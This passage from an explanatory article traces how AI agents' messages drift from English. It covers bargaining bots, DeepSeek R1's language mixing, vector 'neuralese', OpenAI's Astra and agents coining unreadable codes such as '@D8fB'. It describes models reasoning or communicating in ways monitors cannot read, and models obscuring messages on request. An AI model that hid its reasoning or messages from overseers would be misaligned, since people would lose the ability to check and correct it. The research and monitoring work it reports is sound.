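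Kahn asked Batra about the episode for Fortune in February 2026, when posts on Moltbook, a message board for AI agents, set off similar headlines. "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out," Batra said. He thought people were reading intentions into behaviour that had ordinary mechanical explanations, and that this "tells us more about ourselves than the bots". He added that the newer agents had probably learned from text that included coverage of his experiment. Kahn distinguishes the two cases, because the Facebook bots changed their language through reinforcement learning while the models on Moltbook were no longer in training. But he warns that future agents might develop private codes if they learned continuously from rewards while working together.

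### Measuring drift with a translation game

Bargaining is a poor way to study language drift, because nobody can say exactly what "balls have zero to me" should have been. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela solved this problem by using a translation task. One agent read a French picture caption and wrote a message in English. A second agent read only the English and wrote a German caption. The reward depended on the German, but the researchers also had a human English version of every caption to compare with the messages.

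They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Before training on the game, the agents scored 27.2 for English and 16.3 for German. After both agents had trained for reward, the German score rose to 24.5 and the English score fell to 12.4.

Some English words had acquired new meanings. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child", and the German agent correctly wrote "kind", the German word for child. No training text linked the two words. Another message described an old man as "a old teaching", and the German agent still translated it as an older man. These messages are much better evidence of a new code than "to me to me", because the French shows what the sender had to express and the German shows what the receiver understood.

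Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English to which a separate language model gave a high probability, which discouraged "table table table". They also rewarded messages from which an image-matching program could identify the right picture. This discouraged "punk", because that word does not help to find a picture of a child.

In 2020 Lu and colleagues tried other ways of anchoring the models to English in the same game. One was supervised self-play, which, like Facebook's method, combines practice with training on human examples. Another was seeded iterated learning, described earlier. In each cycle, a copy of the model trained on the task for 4,000 steps, and the original then imitated the copy for only 200. The original learned the copy's regular habits in that time but not all of its oddities, and it usually ended up writing sentences more likely to occur in English than the copy's.

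When the researchers stopped the cycle of copying and imitation and let ordinary training continue, the English got worse at once while the German kept improving. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, report that supervised self-play can collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning fits human text less well. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

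### Fluent English with a private meaning

Another way to measure drift is to test whether people still understand the messages. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman had a speaker describe one of two similar cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker trained only to write captions succeeded with people 78 per cent of the time. After training for reward with a listener that was also learning, it succeeded with that listener 82 per cent of the time but with people only 62 per cent. One of its descriptions was "it is camping camping", followed by more repetitions of "camping". With a KL penalty, which discourages the speaker from moving away from the original model's probabilities, its success with people was 69 per cent, still lower than without any reward training.

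The researchers got better results when they left the caption model unchanged and trained a separate network to choose among 20 captions it wrote. The best version succeeded with people 86 per cent of the time. The reward could not damage the grammar because it never changed the caption model.

But the choice of sentence could still take on a private meaning. In another test, the speaker chose only from captions that people had written. When only the choosing network learned, the speaker succeeded 92 per cent of the time with people and 88 per cent with its listener. When both agents' image networks learned as well, success with the listener rose to 96 per cent and success with people fell to 88. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. The agents might have been using the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or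 the darker picture.

The researchers call this pragmatic drift and consider it the most severe kind. A person can see that something is wrong with "camping camping camping" but not with "Mike has a hat". Practising with a fixed listener, as Facebook's agents had done, helped some of the speakers. It raised the success rate with people from 69 to 75 per cent for the speaker with the KL penalty.

### Separating strategy from wording

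He and colleagues returned to bargaining but did not use reward to train the wording. Their system had three parts. A set of rules reduced each message to a short label, so that "How about 150?" became propose(price=150). A network read the labels so far and chose the next one. A third part then found a suitable sentence from the human dialogues and filled in the price. Only the network that chose the labels was trained for reward, so it could learn to bargain hard but not to write "i i i".

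He and colleagues tested the system on Facebook's game and on a new one based on second-hand goods from the website Craigslist. In Facebook's game, agents that practised for points scored 3.3 with this separation and 2.9 when they chose every word themselves. Their ratings for human-like behaviour were 2.8 and 1.7 respectively. On Craigslist the separated agents again seemed more human, but they reached a deal in only 22 per cent of negotiations, against 31 per cent for the others. Some of these negotiations failed because the agents refused to compromise, as Facebook's had, and not because of their language. Their practice partner usually gave in after a few turns, so they had learned to hold out. Agents that instead combined imitation with hand-written bargaining rules scored 5.2 points in Facebook's game and were rated 4.2 for human-like behaviour.

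### What the anchors cost

The table compares training for reward with and without each anchor. Scores in the translation games are in BLEU points, and they measure task performance in German and drift in English.

| Game | Anchor | Task score, without and with | Closeness to human language, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2019 | reward for likely English | 24.5, 27.7 | 12.4, 23.6 |
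| Translation, 2019 | likely English and pictures | 24.5, 28.1 | 12.4, 24.8 |
| Translation, 2020 | sender not trained | 27.1, 22.0 | 14.5, 29.4 |
| Translation, 2020 | human examples, normal weight | 27.1, 27.4 | 14.5, 29.7 |
| Translation, 2020 | human examples, five times the weight | 27.1, 24.6 | 14.5, 30.8 |
| Translation, 2020 | seeded iterated learning | 27.1, 28.3 | 14.5, 29.4 |
| Choosing a picture | KL penalty | 82%, 79% | 62%, 69% (success with people) |
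| Dividing items | strategy separated from wording | 2.9, 3.3 points | 1.7, 2.8 out of 5 |

Anchors often did not lower the task score, and several raised it, but the strictest ones did lower it. Freezing the sender lowered the German score by about five points, and giving the human examples five times the weight lowered it by two and a half.

These results bear on premise 2, that another code does at least as well as human language. The drifted codes beat the English that the agents started with, but they were usually no better than English that had adapted to the task under an anchor. The agents had not left English for something better. Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors helped by leaving fewer possible languages to search, which made the messages more stable. The receiver had also learned to read English before the game began, so a sender that kept to English could use that knowledge.

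All these models were small, and their tasks were close to ordinary uses of language. A code might have a larger advantage in a task that English describes badly, or in one that rewards short messages, which none of these experiments did.

### Why the penalty spread

Most of these anchors need something a developer may not have. Grounding needs pictures that match the text, supervised self-play needs good human examples, and separating strategy from wording needs a list of possible moves. A KL penalty works for any task and needs only a copy of the model from before reward training, which every developer has.

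The penalty also discourages repetition, which a simple reward for likely English may not do. Lu and colleagues show that it has two parts:

*KL divergence = average surprise to the original model − variety of the new model's messages*

Suppose the original model uses 16 sentences equally often, so each has a probability of 1/16, or a surprise of four bits. A new model that keeps the same mixture also has four bits of variety, so its divergence from the original is 4 − 4 = 0. A model that always writes "i need the ball", one of the 16, has no variety, so its divergence is 4 − 0 = 4. A reward for likely English is the same for both models, because every sentence they write is equally likely under the original model.

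Rewarding variety does not always help. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a KL penalty gave worse German and worse English than no anchor, and they blamed the part of the penalty that rewards variety. Without that part, the penalty gave better results than no anchor, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

There was another reason to use the penalty with general-purpose language models. OpenAI's 2019 work on human preferences took its reward from a network that predicted which text people would prefer. Like Facebook's fixed copy, such a network stands in for a person, and it is reliable only on text like the examples it learned from. A model trained hard to raise the network's score can end up producing strange text that scores highly but that people dislike. The penalty keeps the model's output close to ordinary text, where the predictions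 are more reliable. This reason is weaker when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, because strange wording won't make a wrong answer pass.

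## Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English

Reasoning models write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back before the next step. To train these models, developers use programs that can check the answer to a mathematics problem without looking at how the solution was written.

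The same model writes and reads the reasoning text, so nobody else has to understand it. If the reward also depends only on the answer, premise 1 holds and premise 4 nearly holds. Like Facebook's chatbots, the models have already learned human language before the training for reward begins.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two such models. The company trained the earlier one, R1-Zero, from a base model that had only learned to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers, regardless of the words it used in the reasoning.

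For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each one with the rest of the group:

*advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of the right attempts more likely. If one of them contains a Chinese phrase in the middle of an English sentence, the phrase gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

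R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. But its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

DeepSeek did use a KL penalty, the β term in the earlier formula, but β was only 0.001. Every 400 steps, the company also replaced the copy used for comparison with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore measured how far R1-Zero had moved from its own recent writing, not from the original model's. A penalty like this can slow drift, but it doesn't limit how far the model can drift in total.

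Some of the changes in wording were easy to read. Early in training, R1-Zero hardly used "wait" to interrupt its own reasoning. It used the word occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more after step 8,000. Its reasoning also grew longer, sometimes to thousands of tokens.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added another reward:

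*language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words*

A 1,000-word text with 50 words in the wrong language earns a reward of 0.95. To test how this reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency remained stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. Most of the anchors in the translation games also caused only a small loss. But the reward only measures which language the words belong to, so nonsense made of English words earns the full reward.

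### Whether mixing languages helped

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured mixing in several models on 500 mathematics problems, in English and Chinese versions. These are the results for the Chinese versions:

| Model | Training after text prediction | Problems with a switch of language | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 14.8% | 1.42% |
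| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | also reward for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reward for correct answers only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | examples, correct answers and language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

The Qwen base model already mixed languages a little. Training on human examples and preferences reduced the mixing, and rewarding correct answers greatly increased it. Nearly all the switching was from Chinese into English. On the English versions of the problems, each of these models switched languages at most 0.6 per cent of the time.

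R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had trained R1 not to mix languages. Li and colleagues suggest that their test may have caused this, because they made the models choose the most likely token every time. But DeepSeek's reward was based on counting words, not switches, and R1-Zero did write a larger share of its text in another language (0.82 per cent, against 0.38 per cent for R1).

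To test whether mixing languages helped, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English when it answered the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. They then trained a small program to predict whether switching languages at a given point would help, and used it to guide the model, which raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

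Blocking a language is a crude test of whether it helps a model reason. If English is blocked, a model about to write "undefined" has to find another word, and it may make mistakes because it was interrupted rather than because English was better. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that a higher density of language switching had no significant effect on accuracy. Models did better when they switched accurately, but how fluently they switched made no difference.

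Li and colleagues also followed another model through its training for reward. Mixing increased during training, and among attempts at the same problem, those with mixing were right more often. The problem's difficulty cannot explain this difference, but the length of the attempts might, because mixing becomes more common as reasoning gets longer, and longer attempts may also be more successful.

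Mixing languages therefore seems to help on some tasks, but only slightly and unreliably. Much of the benefit may simply come from having two vocabularies. The English word "undefined" takes one token, while the two Chinese equivalents that Li and colleagues considered take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The models also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", as many Chinese mathematicians might.

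This mixed text combines two human languages, so anyone who reads Chinese and English can follow it. It would be closer to a new code if the choice of language carried its own meaning, for example if the model always wrote guesses in Chinese and confirmed results in English. Li and colleagues found nothing of this kind. Their model sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck, which might help a reader judge its progress, but it often failed to solve the problem afterwards.

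### Compression, residue or private meaning

Other reasoning text, such as the "marinade" of OpenAI's o3 and the nonsensical phrases of DeepSeek's R1, is harder to understand, even for someone who knows every word.

Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary English might be useful compression, with a few words replacing a long explanation. This explanation fits R1-Zero poorly, because DeepSeek did not penalise length and the model's reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek did set a maximum length, but doubled it to 65,536 tokens during training. Compression is more plausible in models whose developers penalise every token during training.

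The phrase might instead be useless but harmless, and may have become more common because it appeared in a few successful attempts. If it doesn't affect the answer, later training puts little pressure on the model to drop it.

Or the odd words may have acquired special meanings, as "punk" came to mean "child" in the translation game. A reasoning model can readily develop such meanings because the same model writes and reads the text, so the writer and reader change together, as they did for the prisoners with copied networks.

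An experimenter could separate these explanations by taking saved reasoning that led to a correct answer, changing only the strange passage, and letting the model continue from there:

| Explanation | Delete the passage | Replace it with a plain-English version | Replace it with a strange passage from another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful compression | fewer right answers | no change, but longer text | fewer right answers |
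| Harmless residue | no change | no change | no change |
| Special meanings | fewer right answers | fewer right answers | fewer right answers |
| Extra time to compute | fewer right answers | no change if the length is similar | no change |

The last row is needed because every token, even a meaningless one, gives the model another step of computation. Deleting a passage could therefore hurt performance even if its words carried no information.

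The plain-English version has to come from a person or another model that reads the words in their usual senses. If the passage is compressed English, a good reader can expand it without losing anything. If "marinade" has a private meaning, the reader will miss it and the answers will get worse. The experimenter could then guess the private meaning by comparing the situations in which the model uses the word, and test a new version based on that guess.

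Any edit may also disrupt the model's reasoning, as blocking English may have done to QwQ. Researchers could measure this effect by making the same edits to ordinary passages. Strange passages might also have different explanations, since a model could use one odd word as an abbreviation and repeat another out of habit.

### Messages made of numbers

All of this reasoning is still text, but the word "neuralese" originally described messages that had never been text. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied networks that learned to send each other vectors, which are lists of numbers, and suggested calling this artificial language neuralese. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction without colliding. An observer could not tell from the numbers whether the cars were sending their exact positions all the time or only announcing when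 they entered and left the junction.

Researchers translated the machines' vectors by comparing what different messages would lead a listener to believe. For example, a car in a driving game might be at the junction 90 per cent of the time when it sends a certain vector. People playing the same game might be there 85 per cent of the time when they say "at the crossing", but only 40 per cent of the time when they say "going". "At the crossing" is the better translation because it leaves the listener with nearly the same belief as the vector. This method needs records of machines playing with machines and of people playing with people, but no examples of vectors paired with English.

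Andreas and colleagues matched messages by the beliefs they give a listener rather than the actions they prompt, because the two methods can produce different translations. In their example, one language has a name for each shape and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. A hexagon has many sides, but "many" also covers a shape of a different size, so a listener who hears it may pull the wrong lever. Translating "hexagon" as "few" gets the right lever pulled but gives the listener a false belief about the shape. Translating by actions would therefore suit someone who only wanted machines and people to work together, but it would mislead someone trying to check what the machines meant.

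They also proved that, in a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, an accurate translation cannot cost much:

*loss of reward ≤ √(2 × divergence between the two beliefs)*

For the vector and "at the crossing", the KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.011. The loss is therefore at most √0.022, or about 0.15. The proof assumes that the listener always chooses the best action given its beliefs.

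Vectors can have grammar-like structure too. *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) matched a trained network's vector messages with human descriptions with the same meaning. It found simple operations on the vectors that corresponded to "not", "and" and "or". If a network applies such operations to new messages and its partner interprets the results correctly, the code passes the test for a language, even without words.

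### Why designers use vectors

A language model already computes with vectors before it chooses each token. If it can choose from 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful, but a vector can represent several possibilities at once, while a token commits the model to one.

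*What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) mentions Coconut, a 2024 Meta system that reasoned without turning its thoughts into words, and a July 2026 study of agents that exchanged messages without words. The agents in the study finished tasks four times as fast as agents that used text, generated 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer tokens, and were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate. Premise 2 is therefore true of vectors for some tasks, and their advantage over English can be large.

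The wording of a model's reasoning can drift from ordinary English without any decision by the developer, though the model still writes in text, as people do. Neuralese, in which models exchange vectors, requires a design decision. A model that reads and writes text cannot start sending vectors, even if they would earn more reward, until somebody builds an input that accepts them and connects it to another model's output. Learning then determines what the numbers mean.

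### OpenAI's Astra

Developers can also let a model do more computation between one token and the next, using a technique called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. This can make a smaller, cheaper model perform better. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique would make OpenAI's new model reveal less of its "thinking".

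OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim explains that GPT-4 could do little in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. But doubling the depth could make a noticeable difference. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 operations in sequence, and an older model can do 100 before it needs to write a note. It would write about ten notes, while a model twice as deep would write about five. The notes would still be in words, but a reader would see half as many intermediate results.

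Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder even without such changes to the architecture. Keeping the reasoning in text is therefore not enough for monitoring if training keeps changing what the text means or causes it to omit important steps.

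Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office. Such reports would be most useful if developers measured several properties separately, since a model can write perfect English while doing most of its reasoning outside the text.

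### Microsoft's warning

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI agents were "beginning to communicate with one another in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese". The remark appears in Dominican Republic Post's *What is neuralese, the AI ‘language’ Microsoft is warning about?* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article. Smith warned the same day in *AI safety can't wait* (2026) that the abilities of the most advanced models may soon outpace effective human oversight.

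Scribner notes that Smith did not name the agents or say how common this was. Researchers have built systems that communicate in vectors, but Smith's statement is not evidence that agents elsewhere have begun to do so on their own. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Microsoft listed among its examples, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages that investigators could read. Al Jazeera wrote that these agents "did not manage to use neuralese", which implies that they might have learned it with more time. To communicate in vectors, they would also have needed software that fed one model's internal numbers into another.

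According to *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), Microsoft's report uses "neuralese" more broadly, for reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or that they cannot understand. This covers vectors, unreadable abbreviations such as "@D8fB" and, taken literally, ordinary English in a log that nobody is allowed to see. These cases need different remedies, because a translator might help with the vectors, whereas people only need access to the log.

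Microsoft's draft code of conduct forbids its models to use neuralese for reasoning or for communicating with other AI systems. The company can enforce this for vectors by not building a channel for them. For text, it would have to keep checking that people still understand what the models write, and perhaps accept a small loss of performance, as DeepSeek did. Even then, the ban may miss words such as "clean null", which everyone can read but which agents have given a local meaning. Baronchelli argues that the usual meaning of neuralese leaves such words out.

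## Language models that compress their messages in repeated tasks

DeepSeek's models drifted from ordinary English as training changed their weights. Language models can also drift from English while their weights stay fixed, because each new message depends on earlier ones. The clearest case is the September 2026 experiment reported in "@D8fB". Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby, Hale Sirin and four colleagues ran it on GlossoGen, an open-source platform they built to study how agents' messages change.

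GlossoGen puts agents in a closed environment, where by default they cannot run code or contact anything outside. It records every message, and researchers can replay a game with one condition changed. They cannot replay the logs of agents doing real work in this way, including the logs from the Hugging Face incident.

### A sick alien and two pictures

In the main game, the sick alien is a cube-shaped Veyru that emits sounds and colours. The stranger can see its symptoms but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, while the doctor on the phone knows the medicine but cannot see the patient. The stranger has to describe the symptoms, get instructions from the doctor, and then report how the Veyru responded, while its condition gets worse.

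This task is harder than a referential game, in which one agent describes and the other chooses. Both agents have to send and receive messages, a requirement that helped the networks in the face-naming game agree on one code. They also treat the same kind of patient repeatedly, so a short form that works once is likely to be useful later.

In the other game, "Spot the Differences", agents under pressure must find where two pictures differ. They need to describe what they see, while the doctor's messages are mostly orders. A code for one task would be of little use in the other, so the fact that new codes appeared in both games makes it less likely that the codes depend on some detail of the alien story.

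### From a sentence to "@D8fB"

The following messages are invented, but they show how a full English sentence could shrink to something like "@D8fB" without the receiver losing track:

| Round | Message | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press the blue side near the front twice | 40 |
| 3 | blue front twice | 16 |
| 5 | blue front 2 | 12 |
| 8 | Bf2 | 3 |

Each version is easy to work out from the one before. Someone who arrives in round 8 has only "Bf2" to go on.

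In this example, the message has lost 28 of the eventual 37 characters by round 5, and a stranger could still guess its meaning. The last step removes only nine more and makes the message opaque. It may save no tokens, because "blue" and "front" are common words that usually take one token each, while an odd string may need several. How far agents compress their messages therefore depends on whether the designers count characters, which favours strings like "@D8fB", or tokens, which gives clipped English a better chance.

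"@D8fB" is also longer than it would need to be if it were just a label for one instruction in a list. Two characters chosen from the 62 capital letters, small letters and digits can distinguish 3,844 instructions, and the four after the "@" can distinguish nearly 15 million. The extra characters may be padding, or each may carry a separate piece of the instruction, which would fit Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' finding that the codes were compositional.

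### Three conditions

New codes arose only when the agents had to be efficient, could discuss their strategy between rounds and ran on the most capable models.

The need for efficiency is the least surprising, since language models tend to write too much. Carmeli and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2025 study by Vaduguru and others. In repeated games, models that handle both text and pictures developed efficient conventions, provided that both success and message length counted.

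The postmortem, a discussion between rounds, makes it much easier to agree on a code. The warehouse robots had to send a long list before their code saved them anything. If talking in the postmortem does not use up the patient's time, agents can share such a list there, and the code saves time from the first message that uses it. They can also repair the code. When the stranger has misread an instruction, the doctor can find out why instead of having to guess from the Veyru's death.

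To shorten its messages, a model has to notice that a pattern will recur, propose a short form for it, and use that form the same way every time. A model that forgets its own abbreviations would communicate better in ordinary English.

### Learning a code from use

Learning an existing code was much easier than inventing one. Newcomers, including weaker models, actively learned the code from usage alone.

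A group therefore needs a strong model only once, to establish a code. A company might test its cheapest model alone, find that it always writes English, and then put it in a team where it could learn a code that a stronger model has already established. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that mixed groups can develop abilities beyond those of their weakest members. They see this as potential for cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones worked out, and which researchers had previously found only in people. That would require newcomers to improve the code as well as learn it. The best evidence of improvement would be a code that works better after several generations of newcomers than it did when its inventors left.

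The same result is good news for monitoring, because if a weaker model can learn a code by watching, a model that a company uses to read its agents' messages may be able to learn it too. But the monitor would have to learn the code only by reading, without a newcomer's chance to try out a phrase and see whether its partner does the right thing.

### Shortened English or a new language

GlossoGen's developers want to know what agents' languages look like and which tools can analyse them. A large part of that question is whether the agents have a new language or are writing English in a short form. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that people could not understand the codes. That could happen even if the codes were English, since most people can't read Pitman shorthand, which is a way of writing English.

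The message "@D8fB" could be clipped English or part of a new language. If "D" stood for "dose", "8" for "eight", "f" for "front" and "B" for "blue", it would be a clipped English sentence. But "f" might instead mean "as before, unless the patient has changed colour". English has no single word for that, and the agents would have had to work out where to put it in the message.

Researchers could try to tell the two apart in several ways:

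| Test | Shortened English | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each sign with one English word | The result reads like a telegram | The result makes no sense, or leaves something out |
| Run the same game with agents that begin in Chinese | Signs and their order follow Chinese | Similar rules appear from both starting points |
| Ask for an instruction that nobody has sent before | Agents combine signs in English order | Agents agree on an order that English would not predict |

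The Chinese test is less decisive than it looks, because the models that write Chinese have also read a great deal of English. A code that borrows from English could also still be a new language. Tok Pisin took most of its words from English, but English speakers have to learn its grammar. Agents' codes might likewise begin as abbreviations and acquire their own rules as they pass from one group to the next. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found meaningful parts and new words built from existing pieces, but English has both features, so they would be present whether a code was still abbreviated English or had developed its own rules.

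### How much the designers asked for

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* quotes the researchers as writing that the codes emerged with "no overt instructions to produce coded forms of communication". The agents also had no reason to hide anything from onlookers. Because nobody designed or requested the codes, they meet most of the definition of a spontaneous code.

It is less clear whether people directly rewarded the codes. The designers penalized long messages but did not reward codes as such. An agent could have saved time by leaving out courtesies, reporting only the symptoms that mattered or writing in the style of a telegram. The penalty therefore explains why the messages became short, but they became unreadable because of the agents' own choices. The players in Kanwal and colleagues' experiment similarly came to use "zop" for the common plant without anyone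 telling them to.

The postmortem makes the codes more deliberate, since agents can propose them and vote them down, but the agents did this deliberating themselves. Language models' training data also covers telegraph codes, shorthand and probably the Facebook chatbots, so inventing an abbreviation is easier for them than for a network that starts from nothing.

In real use, companies pay by the token, and a long conversation eventually fills the text that a model can take in. But the company pays the bill, so an agent whose instructions never mention length has no reason to shorten its messages. A time limit, a small message field or a prompt that says "be concise" would give it one. Even without that pressure, agents may coin new expressions. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes slang in long-running simulations that did not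 reward it.

### Codes on request

The benefit of a code is easier to measure when researchers ask for one. In January 2026 Carmeli and colleagues gave a sender and a receiver the same ten pictures and had the sender describe one. In the version where they requested a language, the sender first listed short terms for the pictures, then either passed the list to the receiver or left the receiver to make its own. Each result is an average over 300 rounds.

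With ten characters, the requested language scored 89 per cent on flags, against 79 per cent for English. It also beat English on everyday photographs. A receiver that did not know about the new language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on computer-drawn scenes of geometric shapes.

English recovered when the sender had more room. These are the scores for the same model, GPT-4o, in English alone:

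| Limit on the description | Flags | Everyday photographs | Geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| 5 words | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 words | 97% | 100% | 95% |

Five English words were enough to beat the ten-character code on flags. The code's advantage was that it fit more into a small space, and this advantage disappears when messages can be as long as a short sentence. The researchers also found that models can make messages harder for outsiders to interpret when told to.

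Zhengqi Pei, Qingming Huang and Shuhui Wang applied the idea to reasoning in *When LLMs Develop Languages*. They show a model a few dozen questions with their answers and ask it to invent a symbolic language that uses as few tokens as possible without reasoning any worse. The model writes a card with the symbols, a simple grammar and rules for using them. Other copies of the model, given the same task, write different cards, some strict and machine-like, others close to ordinary prose.

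Next, the model answers a new batch of questions with each card, and the program picks out the shortest correct answers. It gives these back to the model with the cards that produced them and prompts it to improve the cards. The program keeps the best cards unchanged. After several rounds the researchers have a collection of cards, and for each new question the model decides whether to use one, combine several or take more steps.

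On seven sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, models using the method generated between a sixth and a third as many tokens as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, at similar accuracy. Nobody edited the cards or changed the models' weights, but the codes did not arise spontaneously, because people asked for them and selected them for brevity.

The saving is also smaller than the main figure, which leaves out the cards. A model has to read a card before it can use it. Reading is faster than writing, and a company can store the processed card and reuse it, so the method is better suited to many similar questions than to a single one. Harder questions need more steps, so the saving is smaller where reasoning is most expensive.

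### Prompts that another model rewrites

GlossoGen's agents adapt through their conversation, and Pei's through selection among cards. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) instead had a model rewrite the agents' instructions. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two models from different companies. After a batch of rounds, a third model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read one agent's successes and failures and revised that agent's instructions, handling the sender and receiver separately. The program kept a new version if it scored better on a set of test objects.

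The objects were meaningless four-letter strings, such as "zjvx", made from a set of eight letters. The sender had to describe each one in twelve characters using only two symbols, for example "g" and "m", so it could not use English. There were 8⁴ = 4,096 objects and 2¹² = 4,096 possible messages, just enough for each object to have its own. The receiver chose from eight candidates, and after each round both agents learned only whether the choice was right.

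The pair settled on a code that gives each letter three symbols:

| Letter | z | j | v | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the list of letters, from 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Binary number | 001 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
| Message | ggm | mgm | gmm | mmm |

Even with the same table for every position, the agents could have assigned the eight blocks to the eight letters in 40,320 ways. They numbered the letters in order and counted in binary, as a programmer would, so their new code was made of familiar parts. Lewis expected people to settle on the option that stands out, and here that option came from human mathematics.

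With the rewritten instructions and no memory of earlier rounds, the agents identified 90.6 per cent of objects they had never seen. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent. A receiver that knew no code could still reach 58.9 per cent, because a repeated letter produces a repeated block of symbols, which rules out many candidates.

The experiment is weaker evidence that two different models can find a common code by themselves, because by default the same model rewrote both sets of instructions. Anand and colleagues list this as a limitation. Two copies of Claude are likely to arrive at binary numbers independently, and the players then only have to follow the instructions.

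A second game made that code impossible. Objects had three letters from a set of six, and messages had eight symbols. Six letters need three symbols each, or nine in all. But there are only 216 objects and 256 messages, so a less obvious code can fit. The sender can treat the object as a number in base six and write the whole number in binary. With k = 3, b = 5 and q = 4, "kbq" becomes:

*3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142 = 10001110 in binary*

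The original method got only 11.2 per cent right, where guessing would get 5 per cent. The receiver was able to use the code, since it scored 96.8 per cent when the researchers told it the sender's rule. It could not find the rule on its own because it had too few successes to learn from. In one run the agents succeeded in 30 of 471 rounds, and the 19 rounds that the receiver could see contained an average of just over one success. Three successes are often enough to identify the rule, but only for someone who already suspects that it involves base six.

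The sender had the opposite problem, because its optimiser proposed a base-six rule early on but the program discarded it. The receiver was guessing, so the right rule scored no better than a wrong one. Foerster's networks had faced the same obstacle in the button game, where a useful signal brought no reward until another network could interpret it.

Anand and colleagues changed the setup in three ways: they penalised the sender for using one message for two objects, kept successes in the receiver's memory for longer, and let the sender settle before they began to rewrite the receiver's instructions. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, one of ten runs found the full code and scored 87.8 per cent, while the other nine averaged 14.1 per cent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3 per cent. These runs started with a sender that had already settled, so they measure how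 reliably a receiver can learn, not how reliably a pair can develop a code from nothing. With the penalty in place, the sender settled in four of seven attempts.

A person who intercepted "wpppwwwp" would be very unlikely to read it as "kbq" without the successful receiver's instructions, which explain in numbered steps how to turn the symbols into a number, divide by 36 and look up each letter. GlossoGen's postmortem discussions might also explain how to read the agents' messages, if the agents hold them in English. A company that deleted those discussions to save storage would then lose that explanation.

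### What the agents can write down

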